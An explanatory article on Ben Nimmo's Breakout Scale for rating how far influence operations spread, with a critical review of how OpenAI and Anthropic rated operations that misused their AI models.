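# The Breakout Scale: rating influence operations by how far they spread

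## How the scale works

The Breakout Scale rates influence operations in six categories by how far their content spreads. An influence operation is a coordinated and at least partly covert effort to sway public opinion or political decisions, typically through fake accounts, invented news sites or planted documents. Category One, the lowest, covers operations whose posts never spread beyond the group of users who first saw them. Category Six, the highest, covers operations that trigger a policy decision or some other action in the physical world, or that credibly threaten to.

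Ben Nimmo published the scale in September 2020 in *The Breakout Scale*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. At the time, he was director of investigations at Graphika, a firm that analyses social media. He later worked at Meta and then at OpenAI, which has rated operations on the scale in its threat reports since May 2024.

Definitions of an influence operation differ mainly in how much of it has to be secret. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes such operations as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by people who hide who they are or what they want. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, also includes efforts that are only partly covert. The broader definition fits practice better, because many operations spread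 their material through real outlets and through real people who don't know where it came from.

### Why investigators settle for spread

Journalists and policymakers want to know whether an operation made a difference. To answer that properly, an investigator must show that it changed what people believe or do in a way that would not have happened otherwise. This requires knowing what the operators wanted, which users saw the posts, what those users did next, and what they had thought beforehand. Investigators outside the platform usually have none of this information. Surveys from before an operation are rare because only the people running it knew it was coming.

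Platforms give researchers data on the accounts they take down, but according to *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), researchers see little of how users behave after engaging with the content, and the data omits operations that nobody detects. Even a propagandist with full access to the campaign's files can have trouble isolating its effect, because opinion shifts over time and for many reasons. Intelligence agencies have in the past used this uncertainty to inflate their results for bureaucratic gain, which is a good reason to doubt an operator's own success figures.

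Investigators therefore fell back on what they could measure: how many people might have seen a post, how many reacted to it, and whether anyone famous shared it. In his chapter in Smith, Bateman and Jackson's *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (2022), Nimmo complains that each of these measures describes activity on an individual platform and none allows a wider comparison.

His way out was to stop trying to measure effect. An analyst can use the scale without measuring any change in the targets' behaviour, as Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) puts it in introducing a video interview with him. Nimmo is open about the substitution. He writes of "potential impact" and says that he chose the phrase deliberately. The reasoning behind it runs in one direction only: content that never gets in front of an audience cannot influence that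 audience, so a lack of viewers is a sign of failure, but the presence of viewers is not yet a sign of success. (How well spread can stand in for impact is a matter of dispute.)

### Two questions, six categories

An investigator using the scale asks how many communities the content has reached and how many platforms it is on. Nimmo defines a community as a self-defined group of like-minded people who get their news or other content from a common source. Examples include a Facebook group, a cluster of Twitter users who all follow each other, and the readership of a local newspaper. One platform holds many communities. Nimmo also counts newspapers, broadcasters and the public statements of celebrities as platforms. Very occasionally a physical event counts too; his example is somebody handing out toilet paper with Joe Biden's face on it in Times Square.

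A breakout happens when people outside the operation and its first community pick up the content. The size of the first community doesn't matter. A fiercely partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers stays in Category One if they all agreed with it already and nobody spreads its posts elsewhere. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) compared six frameworks for assessing disinformation and found that only Nimmo's counts distinct communities.

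The lower half of the scale depends on how many communities and platforms an operation has reached. An operation in one community on one platform is Category One. If it reaches more than one community on a single platform, or one community on more than one platform, it is Category Two. If it reaches more than one community and more than one platform, it is Category Three. The higher categories depend on who has picked up the content.

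| Category | What puts an operation there | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that retweet each other and that nobody else retweets |
| Two, by platforms | Several platforms, but the content stays in the community where the operators posted it | Secondary Infektion's forged documents |
| Two, by communities | Several communities, all on one platform | The Internet Research Agency on Instagram, October 2019 |
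| Three | Several platforms, with several communities sharing the content on each | QAnon, before the mainstream press covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media report the content uncritically | The *Los Angeles Times* embedding two troll-account tweets, 2017 |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or others with a major following amplify it | The musician Roger Waters repeating a false claim about the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group |
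| Six | A policy response or other concrete action follows, or the operation poses a credible risk of one; in the 2020 version, a call for violence is also enough | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that an influence operation had staged |

An operation can reach Category Two either by posting on several platforms or by reaching several communities on one platform. Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation, posted on more than 300 platforms and forums but got almost no response from real users. In October 2019, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation notorious for its troll accounts, used only Instagram to show memes to conservatives and to supporters of Black Lives Matter, LGBTQ rights and gun rights. Operators can spread to more platforms on their own by opening accounts, but they reach several communities only if people in those groups see the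 content. You therefore can't tell from a Category Two rating alone whether an operation had any authentic audience, meaning real users whom the operators don't control.

Nimmo treats Category Three as a transient stage. Once several communities on several platforms are sharing something, reporters who cover technology and social media are likely to notice, and a careless article would lift the operation into Category Four. The American conspiracy theories Pizzagate and QAnon both spent time in Category Three before the mainstream press covered them. But content can also fade before reaching Category Four, and Nimmo says only that Category Three "can represent a tipping point".

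An article can count for Category Four without endorsing the operation's claims. In 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* ran a story about the backlash on Twitter to Starbucks's plan to hire refugees, and two of the tweets it embedded came from Internet Research Agency accounts. Nimmo counts this because the newspaper showed the tweets to a new audience, including readers who may not use social media. If the outlet also takes the material at face value, the operation benefits from its credibility as well as its readership.

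Nimmo ranks celebrities above newspapers for two reasons. When an electoral candidate repeats an operation's claim, many outlets are likely to cover it at once, rather than just one. Other celebrities, such as pop stars and influencers, can carry the claim to people who take no interest in news.

Nimmo's 2020 ratings used most of the range. He put Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network of spam-like accounts, in Category Two, and Endless Mayfly, an Iran-aligned operation that impersonated news sites, in Category Four. He put DCLeaks, the website that Russian military intelligence used to release hacked emails in 2016, in Category Six. The Internet Research Agency got a Six for its work in 2016 and a Two for 2019. Its ratings could differ because the scale rates what happened to the content, regardless of who posted it or how notorious they were.

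### Secondary Infektion, step by step

Secondary Infektion routinely forged a document, wrote an article around it and posted the two together in as many places as possible. The first step in rating a typical case is to count the platforms. The content appeared on dozens or hundreds of them, which rules out Category One. The second step is to check whether it spread to new communities. Real users hardly ever engaged with the posts, let alone shared them elsewhere, so the content stayed where the operators had posted it. Content on many platforms with no breakout belongs in Category Two, and the rating goes no higher because no newspaper or politician picked up the material.

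In 2019 the operation posted leaked documents online about trade between the United States and Britain. Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition and a candidate for prime minister, presented them to the public a few weeks before the general election. Nimmo rates this Category Five because a politician with a national following showed the content to people who would never have visited the forums where it first appeared. Category Six would require a policy response or some other real-world consequence, or a credible risk of one, and he cites none.

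The operation went from Two to Five, skipping Three and Four, without its operators getting any better at their work. It needed only one amplifier, a person or outlet that passes the content on to a new audience, knowingly or not. Nimmo takes this as a reason to study low-rated operations. Analysts had already catalogued Secondary Infektion's habits while it was failing to spread, and that work made it possible to expose its part in the trade leak.

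### Rating moments, not campaigns

Cases like this make it awkward to give a long campaign a single number. Nimmo's chapter for Smith and colleagues contrasts an Iranian attempt to pose as the Proud Boys, an American far-right group, which lasted one day in 2020, with Indian Chronicles, an operation that ran for fifteen years and repeatedly got its articles into the Indian news agency ANI. He suggests treating a long operation as a sequence of moments with a rating for each, much as a windstorm has gusts and lulls. (The six categories themselves take their inspiration from the system for grading tropical storms.)

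Two Spamouflage videos show the difference. In November 2020 the network posted one about the American epidemic on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. The Facebook page had no followers, and on Twitter only a cluster of the operation's own accounts shared the video. Nimmo rates this a Category Two moment because retweets from those accounts were not a breakout, however many there were. The network posted another video, about the coronavirus in the United States, on the same three platforms. Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to 1.7 million followers, which made it a Category Five moment.

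Nimmo, who invented the scale, sums up Spamouflage as staying in Category Two with occasional breakthroughs to Five. This leaves out late 2020, when, according to the same chapter, the campaign reached Category Three as influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela began to pick up its content. Anyone who reads a single rating for a long campaign needs to know whether it describes the campaign's usual level or its highest.

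### Category Six is partly about danger

Up to Category Five, a higher number means that the content has spread further or found a more powerful amplifier. But in the 2020 version, an operation reaches Category Six if it triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, "or if it includes a call for violence", in the words of the Brookings summary. Taken literally, that clause puts a single forum post calling for violence in Category Six, even if no outsider ever reads it and its spread alone would place it in Category One.

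By 2022 Nimmo had refined the rule so that an operation qualifies if it directly affects the real world, legislation, policymaking or diplomacy, or poses a credible risk of doing so. The risk is credible only if the operation shows both intent and apparent ability in a detailed and specific way. Calling two mutually hostile groups to protest at the same place and time would qualify, but generic threats from someone who shows no sign of being able to carry them out would not. The refined rule excludes the angry post on an empty forum, at least if its author offers no specific plan. Category Six still does not measure spread, because a detailed plan for violence is a credible risk however few people have seen it.

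The policy route does not need a large audience either. Pakistan's government summoned the Swiss ambassador because of an event that Indian Chronicles had run, and a foreign ministry is a very small audience. A member of parliament who reads a false story and calls for the state to defund an organisation would also be enough. By contrast, the false story of a stolen election had spread about as widely as a story can before the storming of the US Congress on January 6, 2021, which Nimmo classes as a major Category Six incident. Because Category Six includes both kinds of case, it makes more sense as a warning than as the highest level of spread.

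### What Nimmo meant the scale for

Nimmo designed the scale for investigators who have just found an operation and must decide what to do about it, so he restricted the evidence to what they can observe, verify and replicate from the moment the content is posted. If they have leads on two operations, they can start with the one in the higher category.

The category also helps investigators decide when to publish. An operation in Category One or Two may be worth watching quietly until they are confident about who runs it. In Category Three, it may be best to tell the platforms first and the public later, since publicity could itself push the operation into Category Four. Operations in Categories Five and Six are more likely to merit immediate exposure. Nimmo also asks investigators to state the category whenever they publish, partly so that others can check it and partly so that reports don't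 make failed operations sound successful.

He cautions that the scale does not measure an operation's actual impact on a society, which would take a later analysis of far more data. Ratings rest on incomplete evidence, and investigators should revise them when they find more or when the operation achieves a new breakout. The chapter also sets no minimum number of shares or users for a breakout, so investigators have to judge whether a few retweets from strangers lift an operation from Two to Three.

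Most of the alternatives are even vaguer. Of the six frameworks that EU DisinfoLab compared, only the Breakout Scale and its own Impact-Risk Index had specific indicators, a scoring system and thresholds. They were also the only two with some implicit way of flagging high-risk cases. EU DisinfoLab is not a neutral judge of its own index, but it presents the two as complementary, with the index for single hoaxes and Nimmo's scale for operations.

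### Who else uses it

People outside the organisations Nimmo has worked for also use the scale. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, introduces it as a framework that researchers use to characterise reach. The *Guide to Monitoring Disinformation Attacks*, a handout for Democratic campaigns in the United States, includes the scale so that staff can judge whether a false story about their candidate is worth answering. Staff may therefore rate a story without knowing whether an operation is behind it, much as Nimmo did with Pizzagate.

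The AI company Anthropic applies the scale to operations that misuse its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites, published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and used more than 250 fake accounts to comment on them. Anthropic found no breakout beyond the network's own activity and put the operation in Category Two. A platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia got the same rating. It ran about a thousand fake accounts, and its dashboard showed figures in the millions for one senior official's account, which Anthropic could not verify. Under Nimmo's rules, neither the volume of output nor engagement that operators fake counts towards a higher category.

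Anthropic rated a Russian operation in the Central African Republic Category Four. Its operator used Claude to prepare pro-Russian material that a radio station in the capital, Bangui, broadcast daily and that Telegram channels and local news outlets also carried. The rating is reasonable, mostly because local outlets picked the material up. The radio broadcasts are weaker evidence because, according to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary company Wagner had created and funded the station in 2017. A broadcast there is closer to an operation using its own channel than to a newsroom being fooled.

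## What OpenAI's case reports show

The investigators Nimmo had in mind start from posts that are already public. OpenAI first finds accounts that are misusing its models and reads the operators' requests, and then has to find out where the resulting material ended up.

### From a ChatGPT account to a rating

Bad Grammar, one of the five cases in OpenAI's report *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (May 2024), was a Russian network that OpenAI named after its ungrammatical English. The operators used OpenAI's models to debug code, apparently for automating posts on Telegram, and then to write political comments in reply to particular posts. Investigators found public Telegram comments matching this text from at least a dozen accounts. Very few of the comments had any likes or replies, and they usually didn't outnumber other people's replies under a post. OpenAI put the network in Category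 One because it stuck to a single platform and got no significant amplification from outside.

Engagement figures often take judgement to interpret, because operators fake them. Doppelganger, a Russian operation, had posts on X with around 1,000 shares each but no likes or replies, which OpenAI took as a sign that the shares were fake. On 9GAG, a meme-sharing site, three to five accounts replied to each of the operation's posts with comments like "hahaha" or "lol". Those accounts never engaged with anything else, and most were created on the same day. A typical post got 5 to 10 upvotes, mainly from the operation's own accounts, and 15 to 200 downvotes.

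The downvotes presumably came from real people, so Doppelganger did have some audience. OpenAI found that it had earned no "substantial positive engagement". That wording is narrower than Nimmo's definition of a breakout, which doesn't depend on whether the people who pick up the content like it. The difference probably doesn't matter here, since downvoting a post or calling its author a bot doesn't spread it anywhere new.

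For the higher categories, investigators look for news coverage and public figures repeating or reacting to the material. Sometimes they find leads in the operators' own reports. Dark Clark, a Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI exposed in October 2026, used ChatGPT mainly to write progress reports to an unknown superior. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI found stories in the Peruvian and Polish press that matched one of the claims in these reports. It also found the operators taking credit for events they had nothing to do with, and warned readers not to take the operators' claims of impact at face value.

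### The ratings

The table lists 13 operations by the date of the report that gave the rating.

| Report | Operation | Origin (where known) | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Bad Grammar | Russia | One |
| May 2024 | Doppelganger | Russia | Two, for the activity related to OpenAI's models |
| May 2024 | Spamouflage | China | Two |
| May 2024 | International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM) | Iran | Two |
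| May 2024 | Zero Zeno | Israel | Two |
| October 2024 | STORM-2035 | Iran | Two, low end |
| October 2024 | Corrupt Comment | — | One |
| October 2024 | Stop News | Russia | Three, as first rated |
| February 2025 | Sponsored Discontent | China | Four |
| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs | China | One |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute | Russia | Three, lower end |
| October 2026 | Dark Clark | Russia | Five |
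| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines | Iran | Four for its articles, Two for its comments |

OpenAI gave these operations 14 ratings, including separate ratings for the two halves of Bogus Bylines. There are three Ones, six Twos, two Threes, two Fours, one Five and no Sixes. Bot Mutiny reports that the Five was the first OpenAI had given to an operation it disrupted.

The table includes fewer than half of the 30 covert influence operations OpenAI had exposed by October 2026, with the largest gaps in 2025 and early 2026. It shows the range of the ratings better than it shows how common each one is. It also can't establish a trend. None of the five operations from May 2024 got past Category Two, and the last three in the table all reached Category Three or higher, but three cases are a very small sample, and OpenAI had already rated Sponsored Discontent a Four in early 2025.

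OpenAI also grades within categories. It put STORM-2035 at the low end of Two and the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" that Russian operators promoted, at the lower end of Three. Typical posts about the institute got few views, and its official accounts had few subscribers, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI describes "some indications of breakout" but, like Nimmo, sets no minimum for what counts as a breakout.

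### Two low ratings

IUVM is an Iranian organisation that outside researchers have studied since 2018. In 2024, people associated with it used OpenAI's models to write and proofread English and French articles for its website, usually the day before publication. They also used the models to generate tags for the articles, and the website once published part of a model's reply to the operator as a tag.

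To rate the operation, OpenAI looked beyond the website for accounts carrying the IUVM name. As of May 23, 2024, it had found three. The TikTok account had 10 followers or subscribers, and those on the Russian social networks VKontakte and Odnoklassniki had 76 and 274. The total audience was at most 360, since some people may have followed more than one account. The operation is above Category One because it used several platforms, and it stays in Category Two because it had no breakout or significant engagement on any of them.

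OpenAI gives no visitor figures for the website where the articles appeared, and follower counts on three neglected accounts are only indirect evidence of how many people read the articles. Still, if many people had read them, some would probably have shared them, and OpenAI found no sign of that.

IUVM ranks one category above Bad Grammar because it had opened accounts on more sites. This is odd, because IUVM was publishing to almost nobody, whereas Bad Grammar commented on posts in Telegram channels that already had readers.

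The other case, "Tech and Tariffs", comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). Users of a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China generated short comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. They told the model to draw President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. One user called the social media accounts they ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments.

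OpenAI found the material on X, posted by accounts that were probably fake. Some accounts in the same network falsely claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. Most of the posts had little or no visible engagement. OpenAI also looked for evidence that the false story about ChatGPT had spread beyond X or that any authentic account with a large following had amplified it, but found none. It therefore rated the activity Category One.

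OpenAI says that a set of accounts in the network had "few or no followers", but it gives no totals for followers, posts or replies like those it gave for IUVM, so this rating is harder to check. It is still plausible, since X had suspended the accounts in that set, apparently on its own initiative.

The same report covers a second campaign, "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. Posing as Americans, they complained that data centres were pushing up household electricity bills, and they linked to genuine news stories about power prices. OpenAI found no meaningful breakout, but its report doesn't give this campaign a category, so the table leaves it out. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that OpenAI had rated the two campaigns "a 1 and 2", which would make "Data Center Bandwagon" a Category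 Two. That would fit OpenAI's description of posts on multiple platforms.

### More output, same trouble finding readers

All five operations in OpenAI's May 2024 report, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, used the company's models to generate content. Zero Zeno, run by the Israeli political campaign firm STOIC, used them to write articles and comments, invent personas, and then reply to its own posts. Spamouflage used them to write both the opening post and the replies in a conversation on X attacking the Chinese dissident Cai Xia. OpenAI said the models let operators produce more text, with fewer language errors, than they could have managed alone.

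Hardly anyone read what these operations posted. For some of Spamouflage's posts, the only views that OpenAI could detect came from its own investigators. One video on a Zero Zeno YouTube channel had no views. OpenAI distinguished between "effort and effect" and argued that AI had increased only the effort. Content needs a distribution system, and it has to compete with everything that real people post. In an interview carried by LAist, Nimmo said that operators without a credible way of putting content in front of people were going to struggle.

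To tell whether AI made a difference, you need to know how an operation was doing before it used AI, so low engagement alone doesn't show that AI had no effect. Spamouflage allows a reasonable comparison because researchers had followed it since 2019 and had rarely seen it reach authentic audiences, with or without AI. Nobody had reported on Bad Grammar before, so there is no earlier record to compare against.

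The findings are also dated, because they concern models from early 2024, when DALL-E 3 was OpenAI's latest image generator and some operators carelessly published the model's refusals along with its answers. They are weak evidence of what a competent operator could do with the models of late 2026.

The best later evidence comes from Bogus Bylines, one of two cases in OpenAI's October 2026 report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Antoniuk (2026) describes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* how the Iranian operators posed as seven journalists. They used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to prepare pitches to editors. Roughly a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published nearly 100 articles under the seven names. The operators also generated batches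 of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies.

This is close to a controlled comparison because the same operators used the same AI tool for both the articles and the comments. The articles reached Category Four, while the comments stayed in Category Two. The obvious explanation is that only the articles ran in outlets that already had readers, which supports what OpenAI said about distribution in 2024.

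It also complicates the idea that AI only helps with output. In NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, said that AI had helped the Iranians write prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that they would have struggled much more a few years ago. If he is right, AI also helped with distribution, because editors decide what their outlets publish and fluent English helps to persuade them. It is hard to say how far this explains the Four rating. One of the fake authors posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts before publication. Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, supports Linvill's point better, since it published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors.

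OpenAI now says that, across the 30 operations in its case reports, those that get material into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. That is believable, but using the ratings to confirm it would be circular, because uncritical press coverage earns an operation a Four whether or not many people read it.

Dark Clark has the highest rating in the table, but AI-generated propaganda had little to do with it. In most cases OpenAI didn't see the operators using its models to create campaign content. They used ChatGPT for some fakes, including supposedly leaked documents, but much of what their front organisation published seems to have been original research by people in Latin America who didn't know they were working for Russians. NPR reports that OpenAI considered Dark Clark the widest-reaching operation it had found because a politician had responded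 publicly to one of its stories. A Breakout Scale rating in these reports describes how far an operation spread, whether AI produced most of its content or only helped with paperwork.

### What the record leaves out

OpenAI can find an operation this way only if the operators use OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that some operators use several AI models at different stages of their work. Others may avoid OpenAI altogether. According to the OpenAI report on the two Chinese campaigns, China's strategy of "cyber special operations" favours Chinese open-weight models, which operators can download and run on their own computers, where OpenAI can't see what they do. It's quite possible that the more careful operators choose such models, in which case the published cases would make influence operations look clumsier than they are.

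OpenAI said in its 2024 summary that it does not always know how people distribute what its models generate, so it may have the operators' prompts without knowing how far the output spread. An investigator who misses a successful post will rate the operation too low. Rating it too high is less likely, because a higher rating requires some evidence of a breakout.

OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish. The May 2024 report says it describes some of the company's investigations, and OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) calls its cases a sample. Neither report says how many cases were left out, so the published ratings can't be used to calculate a success rate for influence operations that use AI.

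A low rating can partly reflect how quickly companies acted against an operation. In May 2024 Zero Zeno began posting about the Indian elections, and OpenAI disrupted some of that activity less than 24 hours after it began. Nobody can know whether it would have found an audience in a month. Meta and X had already disabled many of the operation's accounts, and OpenAI warned that the engagement figures might be incomplete as a result. Quick action can't explain all of the low ratings, though. Spamouflage had been running for years, and the first Bogus Bylines article dates from July 2025, some fifteen months before OpenAI's report.

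OpenAI also varies what it includes in a rating. Its Two for Doppelganger covers only "the activity that was related to the use of our models", the work of four clusters of accounts within a larger operation. In "Tech and Tariffs", by contrast, OpenAI considered the posts about compromised ChatGPT data even though its models had apparently written none of them. The rating for the International Burke Institute likewise covers an operation whose website articles came from elsewhere. Both approaches are defensible, but a rating for part of one operation isn't comparable with a rating for the whole of another.

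Finally, OpenAI is judging the misuse of its own product. Low ratings suit it because it would like the public to think its models have done little harm. It had a further interest in June 2026, when it accused a Chinese network of stirring up opposition to data centres while it was raising money to build them. CyberScoop said OpenAI was "not a neutral party". TechSpot noted that a sceptic would expect the company to portray such opposition as a Chinese campaign, and that electricity prices really had risen near data centres.

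The report doesn't go as far as that sceptic would expect. It says the campaign tried to exploit existing concerns and appears not to have shifted public opinion, and Nimmo told CyberScoop that the debate already existed. OpenAI also gave Dark Clark a Five. The rating did OpenAI less harm than it might have, since the operators had mostly used ChatGPT to write to their boss.

Nimmo invented the scale, he is the only named author of the May 2024 report, and CyberScoop names him as the author of the June 2026 one. This probably makes the ratings more consistent, because few people know the rules better. But it also gives him a stake in the scale looking useful, and an independent rater would have trouble checking the results. Outsiders can visit the web domains that OpenAI publishes and count the followers of any accounts still online, but they can't see the prompts that tie those accounts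 to the operation or the cases that OpenAI decided not to publish.

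## Ratings that were high, doubtful or revised

If the Breakout Scale works as Nimmo intended, two careful investigators with the same evidence should give an operation the same category. The direct way to check would be to have several people rate the same cases separately. OpenAI gives only one rating per case, so the next best check is whether it rates cases with similar evidence similarly. It generally does for operations that nobody read, but it is less consistent for those that reached a few real people.

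### Stop News

Stop News was a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company. *Operation “Stop News”* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the operators used OpenAI's models to write short comments for X and articles for websites posing as news outlets in Africa and Britain. Social media users mostly ignored them. Most of the X accounts had fewer than a hundred followers, and Meta counted 2,100 followers in total on Facebook and Instagram.

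On that evidence alone, the operation belonged in Category Two. But a school in Wales, a church in Yorkshire and an association of chambers of commerce in California had notices on their websites announcing "information partnerships" with the fake outlets. Typically, the outlet would publicise the organisation and in return could approach its members, for example through joint publications. OpenAI took the notices as evidence that real people in different contexts were engaging with the operation, and rated it Category Three. It said it didn't know how the partnerships had come about or whether the outlets had kept in touch with their partners.

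In June 2025, VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign digital interference, published a technical report with the British Foreign Office and the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service. According to EEAS's *African initiative* (2025), the report exposed the covert activities of African Initiative, a Russian news agency that operates in Africa. OpenAI quotes the report's finding that the supposed partnerships "exploited technical flaws on these external sites", which let the operators add text without the administrators' knowledge. The school and the church had probably never agreed to any partnership. That October, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) lowered the rating to Two.

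OpenAI had also wondered what the operators wanted from a Welsh school, and VIGINUM's findings suggest an answer. Bukedde's *Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts* reports that the fake outlets ran several thousand articles, mostly about subjects like cinema, sport and music, apparently to get other media to link to them. Links from established websites can help a site rise in search results, so a page on the school's website could have been useful even if no parent saw it.

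The new evidence explains why the rating changed, but the Three was doubtful from the start. A breakout requires outsiders to pick up the operation's content, and OpenAI never reported that any partner had shared an article. A stricter investigator could have given the operation a Two in October 2024 without knowing about the technical flaws.

By 2025 the operators had begun making short videos with an AI-generated newsreader. Their YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, and one TikTok video had 63,300. OpenAI still rated the operation Category Two because it saw no evidence that anyone had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them. This is a fair reading of the rules, but they are an awkward fit for a platform that recommends videos to strangers. The TikTok channel had about 1,900 followers, so unless the views were fake, most people who watched its most popular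 video probably didn't follow it. It is unclear whether those viewers belong to the operation's first community or to several new ones.

### A few real replies

OpenAI's October 2024 report also rated four cases not in the table above. One was A2Z, a network that praised the government of Azerbaijan and argued about politics in at least eleven languages. OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024) is based on a sample of around 150 accounts on X and Facebook. The most popular account investigators found on X had 222 followers, and no Facebook post they saw had more than 36 reactions. But real people sometimes replied. In one Turkish thread, two argued with a fake account about Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. OpenAI rated A2Z a high Two and saw a risk that it would reach Category Three.

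Bet Bot was a gambling spam network that ran accounts posing as sports fans on X. It apparently sent people links to betting sites in private messages. OpenAI couldn't see these messages. Its only evidence came from the operators' use of its models, where the inputs looked like messages from real users and the outputs looked like replies. Many of these people were suspicious of the links or said they didn't gamble online. OpenAI still judged that the network could break out of the fake personas' "own echo chamber", and rated it Category Two although it used a single platform. OpenAI acknowledged that its evidence was partial and that Bet Bot didn't seem to be trying to influence politics.

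The ratings of A2Z and Bet Bot are hard to reconcile. If a reply from a real person shows that an operation has reached a second community, then A2Z, which got replies on two platforms, meets the definition of Category Three. If it doesn't, because replying to a post is different from passing it on, then A2Z is an ordinary Two and Bet Bot is a One. Bad Grammar also got a few likes and replies on a single platform, and OpenAI rated it a One.

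These networks are hard to rate partly because they mostly commented under other people's posts, whereas Nimmo's rules assume that an operation starts in a community of its own. An investigator could treat the fake accounts as the first community, but then every stranger who reads a comment is an outsider, and hardly any commenting network would stay in Category One. Or the investigator could treat the thread's existing readers as the first community, so that a comment breaks out only when one of them shares it elsewhere. The second approach seems better, since it doesn't give an operation a higher rating merely for commenting under a busy post. But it is still unclear whether a network that comments in Turkish, Italian and German threads has started in one community or three.

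A2Z's "risk" of reaching Category Three is also odd, because below Category Six the scale rates what has already happened. By the time OpenAI published the rating, it had banned the operators, and the accounts it had identified had been silent for many weeks, including during elections in the EU, Britain and France.

### Trending hashtags in Rwanda

A network in Rwanda used ChatGPT to write thousands of posts on X praising the ruling Rwandan Patriotic Front before the country's elections. Some accounts posted hundreds of times an hour. The posts OpenAI found each had fewer than ten replies, likes or shares, which would normally put the network in Category One. But hashtags the network promoted sometimes appeared among the country's top ten trends, where people who didn't follow its accounts might have seen its posts.

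The party's official account, with more than 300,000 followers, also repeatedly posted #ToraKagame24, one of the network's main hashtags. OpenAI concluded that open-source research couldn't show how much the AI-generated posts had contributed to the trends, and rated the network "potentially" Category Two.

Even to establish how far the posts had spread, OpenAI had to ask what would have happened without the operation, a question Nimmo had hoped to avoid. If the hashtags would have trended anyway, the network gained at most a place in a crowded list of search results. A rating of One would have been at least as defensible, given how few people responded to any of the posts. Readers can infer this from the word "potentially", but that word is lost when someone copies the rating into a spreadsheet.

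### The "Russian troll" hoax

The highest rating in the October 2024 report went to a joke or a provocation, probably by someone in the United States. On June 18, 2024, an account on X posted what looked like a ChatGPT error message, containing an instruction in Russian to argue in support of the Trump administration and a notice that the user's credits had run out. People took the account for a Russian troll that had accidentally exposed itself.

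The message was fake. Its code was invalid, it misnamed OpenAI's model, and someone had apparently written it by hand. The same account had earlier used OpenAI's models to start arguments about fantasy gaming, motorcycles and whether the earth is flat.

The hoax's original post had five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes. Posts about it spread at least a thousand times further, reached LinkedIn and Reddit, and prompted questions from journalists. OpenAI rated the hoax at the upper end of Category Three, and said that it would have approached Category Four "if mainstream media had amplified it". The reasoning follows Nimmo's rules closely. Screenshots count because they carried the same content to new communities. Journalists' questions don't count as media amplification because they aren't published articles. The report also cites a published debunking, which doesn't count either because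 the coverage has to be uncritical.

It is less clear that the hoax belonged in a ranking of influence operations. OpenAI found one ChatGPT account and one X account, with no sign of a coordinated campaign. The rating also depends entirely on a post that OpenAI's models didn't write. In the same report, OpenAI rated Corrupt Comment, a network that attacked the foundation of the late Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, but limited that rating to activity related to its models. If it had done the same for the hoax, it would have rated only quarrels about motorcycles, and there is no evidence that those spread. Two investigators could agree on every fact about the hoax and still rate it two categories apart if they disagreed about which posts to rate.

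### Does a paid article count?

The people behind Sponsored Discontent, probably a Chinese operation, used ChatGPT to write short comments attacking the dissident Cai Xia. The comments got little engagement. They also used ChatGPT to translate Chinese articles and expand them into long Spanish ones about American homelessness, drug use, political violence and foreign policy. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) lists 19 of these articles that appeared on news sites. Fourteen ran in four Peruvian publications, including *La República*, and the other five ran in Mexico, Ecuador and Spain.

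At least some of the articles were probably paid placements. The Peruvian site Wapa labelled one "patrocinado" (sponsored), and an operator used ChatGPT to translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organisation. OpenAI rated the operation Category Four "because of the wide readership of the Latin American news websites", but said it couldn't independently establish how many people had engaged with the articles.

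Paid articles should arguably count because readers see them in a newspaper whether or not someone paid for them. The *Los Angeles Times* counted as an amplifier when it embedded two tweets without knowing they came from trolls, so an editor's motives don't seem to matter. If a site runs a paid article without a label, readers may trust it as much as any other article, and the operation borrows the credibility that makes press coverage valuable.

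On the other hand, buying space is something the operators do themselves. An operation that opens accounts on five more platforms is rated a Two at most unless real people respond, so it would be strange if buying an advertisement could raise it to a Four. A website's wide readership also doesn't mean that many people read a particular article on it, least of all one in a sponsored section.

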